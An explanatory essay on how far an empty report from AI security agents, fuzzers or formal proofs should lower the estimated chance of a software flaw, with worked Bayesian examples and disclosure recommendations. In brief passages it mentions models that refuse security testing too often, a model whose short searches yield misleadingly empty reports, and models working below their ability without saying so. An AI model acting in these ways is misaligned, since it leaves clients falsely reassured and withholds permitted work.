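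Technical failures seem to be rare in at least one benchmark. BB Arena reports that at least 98.6% of requests succeeded for each of its 20 ranked models. A poor setup is harder to notice. Project Naptime reran Meta's tests and found that some models had scored close to zero mainly because they couldn't run the program.

BB Arena left 11 configurations unranked because they refused too often. Of the 20 it ranked, 19 never refused and GPT-5.6 Sol refused once. Because refusal rates vary this much between models, a client needs the rate for the particular model and the safeguards around it.

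An agent that rarely refuses may still search poorly. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused none of BB Arena's labs but solved none. It proved only 18 of the 400 stages and spent an average of two and a half minutes on each lab, far less than most other models. Every lab contains a vulnerability, so we know the model failed. On an ordinary website, the same short search might have produced an empty report that looked reassuring. A model may also work below its ability without reporting it.

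Finally, a scan may have found vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers have not heard about. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Some of the rest are probably false alarms or duplicates, but a project that had heard nothing from Anthropic couldn't conclude that the scan had found nothing in its code.

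### How much an empty report should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a flaw after an empty report:

P(flaw | empty) = P(empty | flaw) × P(flaw) / [P(empty | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(empty | no flaw) × P(no flaw)]

If the agent's recall is *r*, it misses the flaw with probability 1 − *r*. Assume for now that a program without a flaw always gets an empty report. With a 50% chance of a flaw and 50% recall:

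P(flaw | empty) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 33%

If an agent tests 200 programs, half of which have a flaw, and finds the flaw in 50 of them, it returns 150 empty reports. A third of those 150 programs (50) have a flaw. With 90% recall, the agent returns 110 empty reports, and only ten of those programs (9%) have a flaw.

The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the agent:

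| Chance of a flaw before the test | After an empty report, 50% recall | After an empty report, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

The last row is realistic for a lot of software. Curl has been publishing several new vulnerabilities with almost every release, so anyone who received an empty report on it in August 2026 should have started from a probability close to 100% that it contained undiscovered vulnerabilities. AISLE's six discoveries within days of the empty reports from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools were not very surprising.

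The calculation assumes, among other things, that the agent's recall on a benchmark also applies to this program and that the run worked and reached the flawed code. If there is only an 80% chance that the run did so, an agent with 90% recall has an effective recall of 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and its empty report lowers a 50% chance of a flaw to 22% instead of 9%.

An agent that often raises false alarms will return fewer empty reports. But if it raises them equally often on flawed and sound programs, the effect cancels out of the formula, so false alarms don't change how strongly an empty report suggests that a program is sound.

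Programs often have more than one flaw, which gives the agent several chances to find one. An empty report is then stronger evidence that a program has no flaws than it would be if flawed programs had only one each. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of the listed flaws but missed every listed flaw in only 25% of the repositories. If we use 25% as the chance that the agent finds nothing in a flawed program, an empty report lowers the chance that a program is flawed from 50% to 20%, compared with 34% if we use the recall for individual flaws. This is a rough estimate, because the agent's reports on those repositories may have contained other findings.

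### Why average recall can mislead

An agent with an average recall of 50% may find half of every kind of flaw, or all of one kind and none of another. In the first case, an empty report is some evidence against every kind of flaw, while in the second it rules out one kind and is no evidence about the other.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 programs have no flaw, 50 have a memory error and 50 have a logic bug. The agent finds every memory error and no logic bugs, so it returns 150 empty reports, 50 of them for programs with a logic bug. A program with an empty report has a 33% chance of a flaw, as in the earlier example, but its chance of a memory error has fallen from 25% to zero and its chance of a logic bug has risen from 25% to 33%.

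The chance of a logic bug rises only because each program in this example has at most one flaw, so ruling out a memory error makes the remaining possibilities more likely. If memory errors and logic bugs occurred independently, the chance of a logic bug would stay at 25%. The empty report doesn't make a logic bug less likely in either case.

Real agents are less extreme, but their recall still varies widely. The next table applies the same formula to some of the average scores from Appen's test of 21 models on small web applications. For each kind of flaw, it assumes a 50% chance that the program contains one:

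| Kind of flaw | Average recall | Chance after an empty report |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 87% | 12% |
| User input that runs as a script in a visitor's browser | 55% | 31% |
| Ways around permission checks | 29% | 42% |
| Faults in how the program manages login sessions | 18% | 45% |

For login sessions, an empty report from a typical model in that test would hardly have changed the estimate. The best models would do better than these averages, but a client who knew only one overall recall figure wouldn't know that the rows differ.

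The choice of benchmark causes the same problem. Anthropic's post on its scanning service reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. With 85% in the formula, an empty report lowers a 50% chance of a vulnerability to 13%. But that score comes from crashes that were described in advance. Mythos 5's best blind result on the logic bugs Anthropic tested was 11 of 21. At that rate, an empty report lowers a 50% chance of such a bug only to 32%.

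### The rule of three

When a tool tests a program many times and finds nothing, the result limits how often such tests are likely to find a problem, but it doesn't prove that the program is safe. By the rule of three, if an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the formula for repeated runs, by which an event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of never happening in *n* trials. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing makes this chance equal to 5%:

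(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials, but too high for fewer:

| Runs without a finding | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

So five empty runs are compatible with an agent that would report a real flaw almost half the time. Even 30 empty runs can't rule out an agent that would report the flaw in one run in eleven.

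The rule also limits only the chance that another run of the same kind will report something, not the chance that a flaw exists. An agent that can never recognise a certain flaw will miss it however many times it runs.

Fuzzers run so many trials that finding no crashes puts a very low upper bound on the rate of crashing inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports that OSS-Fuzz was then generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. A day without a crash in one project would put its rate of crashing inputs below about 1.5 in 100 billion.

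But this bound is of little use if an attacker can choose the input. A random guess had roughly a 1 in 10^48 chance of triggering the libwebp flaw, and no feasible number of random tests could establish a bound that small. The attackers could instead work out the right image and send it once.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Böhme asked how much risk remains if a fuzzer has run for a week and found no vulnerability. Hamlet and Taylor had argued earlier that such a result gives no confidence that the program is free of flaws, however long the fuzzer runs.

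Böhme borrows an answer from ecology. A biologist who collects insects in a rainforest will see common species many times and miss many rare ones. If many species in the sample appeared only once, there are probably many more to discover, but if every species appeared many times, few are likely to be missing.

In fuzzing, each input is like an insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program or the memory error it triggers. A standard formula, the Good-Turing estimator, gives the probability that the next input will belong to a new species:

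Discovery probability ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs tested

Suppose a fuzzer has tested a million inputs, and 20 of the paths it discovered were each taken by only one input. The chance that the next input will discover something new is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. A first vulnerability would also count as something new, so if no input has exposed an error yet, this estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains.

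In this example, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 3 in a million. But it doesn't account for whether the fuzzer is still discovering new behaviour, a sign that important parts of the program may remain untested. Böhme's method also estimates how much more testing a project would need to reach a given bound. A client might ask for a discovery probability of at most 1 in 100 million.

Böhme tested the estimates by running the fuzzer AFL on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The errors were fairly small and shrank as the fuzzer tested more inputs. This is good evidence that the method can predict what the fuzzer will discover next.

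However, the estimate covers only flaws the fuzzer can reach and detect, which excludes most logic bugs. A long run with a discovery probability near zero may show only that the fuzzer has exhausted what it can reach.

The formula also assumes that inputs are random draws from a fixed population, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its inputs based on what it has already found. Böhme knew about this problem in 2018 and found that the estimates still worked reasonably well. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later work by Böhme and colleagues showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. The bound from a run that finds nothing can therefore be too optimistic, even for flaws the fuzzer can detect.

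### How a proof differs from an empty report

A fuzzer can test only a sample of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but models can now write many of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the company's work with Theorem as a way to go beyond searching for bugs. Anthropic and Theorem started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz and turned what each test checks into a mathematical statement. Claude then wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

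In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) describes a different set of proofs from the security company Trail of Bits. They formed part of an audit of Miden, a system that lets people prove that a computation was correct without revealing all of its data. The audit included Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic functions written in an unusual low-level language. The two sets of proofs cover different things:

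| | Anthropic and Theorem | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 239 fuzzing entry points for 123 open-source libraries | "A large component" of the Miden core library |
| What the proofs show | For any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | The code meets the specifications in 95 correctness proofs |
| Environment assumed | A single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | A model of Miden's virtual machine, which runs the code |
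| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean |

Each of the 239 entry points is a place where a fuzzing test passes input to a library. No such proof could have succeeded for the two libwebp test programs that reached the vulnerable code, because a single malicious image would have made the statement false. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

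While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is some of the best evidence that code can still have bugs when a fuzzer reports none, because the proofs started from the same tests the fuzzers had used.

But even correct proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out. A function that none of the 239 tests calls could still crash, and a logic bug that never causes a crash could remain. OpenNET also lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware as risks outside the proofs.

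The proofs also apply only to particular compiled versions of the code. Most personal computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so they run different compiled programs. Where Claude had to repair a library before it could complete a proof, the guarantee doesn't cover the unrepaired version.

Trail of Bits' 95 successful proofs aim to show that the code computes the right answer, which is harder than showing that it doesn't crash. But they depend on the specifications and on whether the Lean model behaves like the real virtual machine, and they don't cover the whole library. Using tools it built for the same audit, the company also found that Miden failed to check one of its inputs, a serious flaw that an attacker could have used to forge signatures and steal funds.

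Anthropic's project also included proofs of correct behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal specification of how Python works. To check the specification itself, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs. OpenNET says these were known edge cases, but they show why researchers still need to check a specification even when a program has been proved to match it.

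Flaws also turn up next to code that somebody has proved correct. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes one in lean-zip, a compression program with machine-checked proofs. A malformed 156-byte archive could crash it by making it request far more memory than the computer had. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the code that reads the archive's structure. Böhme mentions another example from 2017, when an attacker stole $31 million on Ethereum. Researchers had proved the underlying protocol cryptographically sound, but the flaw was in its implementation.

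### Do people trust empty reports too much?

*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey of around 450 cybersecurity professionals, conducted in 2025 and 2026 by Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. The share whose organisations relied entirely on AI automation for security testing fell from 29% to 9%, and 78% said that fully automated scanning tools had missed critical vulnerabilities. The share who preferred a mixture of people and AI rose by 22 percentage points to 47%.

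The results suggest that many organisations had trusted automated tests too much and then changed their minds. But the survey can't show how often the tools missed flaws, because a respondent who knew of one missed flaw in a year could give the same answer as one who knew of 50. Respondents could also report only the misses they had learned about. The 78% figure covers automated scanning tools in general, so it may include experiences with older scanners. The published results include no comparable figure for human testers, who also miss flaws.

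Cobalt also benefits if companies decide that automated tools need human help. Its security chief predicts that AI tools without human guidance will produce even more false negatives than current scanners do. A survey of opinions can't test this prediction, because it is about recall.

A second vendor's survey gives a different impression. According to The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026), the security company Intruder surveyed 500 leaders, and 55% said they used AI for penetration testing. Their main worries were data privacy and the safety of live systems, not the quality of the tests. They may have checked the quality and found it good, or they may not have noticed what the tests missed. The survey also found that 96% lacked sufficient testing coverage, so many may use AI on otherwise untested systems. For those systems, even an agent with low recall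 is an improvement, as long as nobody treats its empty report as proof that the system is secure.

Professional testers seem more cautious. CREST, which accredits security testing companies, studied 26 providers and found that 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI and were using it in tests that imitate real attackers. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out the tests by itself (Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*). Their main concerns included staying within the agreed scope and protecting client data, so their caution may not reflect how many flaws they think AI misses.

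None of these surveys measures false confidence directly. An experiment could do so by giving auditors programs with known flaws, some accompanied by an agent's report of no findings. If the auditors found fewer flaws in the programs with reports, the reports would have made them less careful. Liu and Gao's false assurances had this effect on models, and the research they cite on clinicians suggests that people are vulnerable to it too.

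### What an empty report should disclose

Clients could interpret an empty report much better if the tester told them how the test went. CREST's study covers part of this. It says testing companies need to keep records of automated actions, human interventions and decisions that affected the test, and it recommends documenting any change in the test conditions. For example, waiting for a person to approve each step can slow a simulated attack, making it a less realistic test of how quickly the organisation would respond.

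The failures described above suggest a longer list:

| What the tester should disclose | What it helps the client to judge |
|---|---|
| The version of the software, the parts outside the scope, and whether the agent had the source code and documentation | Whether a flaw could lie outside the test, or break a rule the agent didn't know |
| The files, functions or pages the agent examined, and the accounts it used | Whether it reached the relevant code |
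| The model, scaffold, tools, instructions, budget and number of runs, and why each run ended | Whether the agent gave up early or lacked something it needed |
| Failed runs, lost sessions and refusals | Whether the test really took place |
| Findings that a filter or a person rejected, and findings still waiting for review | Whether the agent noticed a flaw that the final report leaves out |
| Human interventions and changes to the test conditions | Whether the same test would give the same result again |
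| The recall of the same setup on similar software, for each kind of flaw | How far to lower the estimated chance of a flaw |

Most of this is easy to provide because a scaffold can record it automatically. BB Arena already publishes refusals, failed requests, cost and average time for each model. Without those figures, nobody could tell that Claude Haiku 5.5's zero came from very short attempts rather than refusals.

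Recall is the hardest item to provide. One way to estimate it is to run the agent on a version of the program from before developers fixed some known flaws. The fixes should be recent enough that the model couldn't have read about them in training. If the agent found eight of ten such flaws, its estimated recall would be 80%, and an empty report on the current version would lower a 50% chance of a flaw to 17%.

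Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate, though. The true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would put the remaining chance between about 2% and 36%. Somebody has also already found the older flaws, so the agent may do worse on flaws still in the program.
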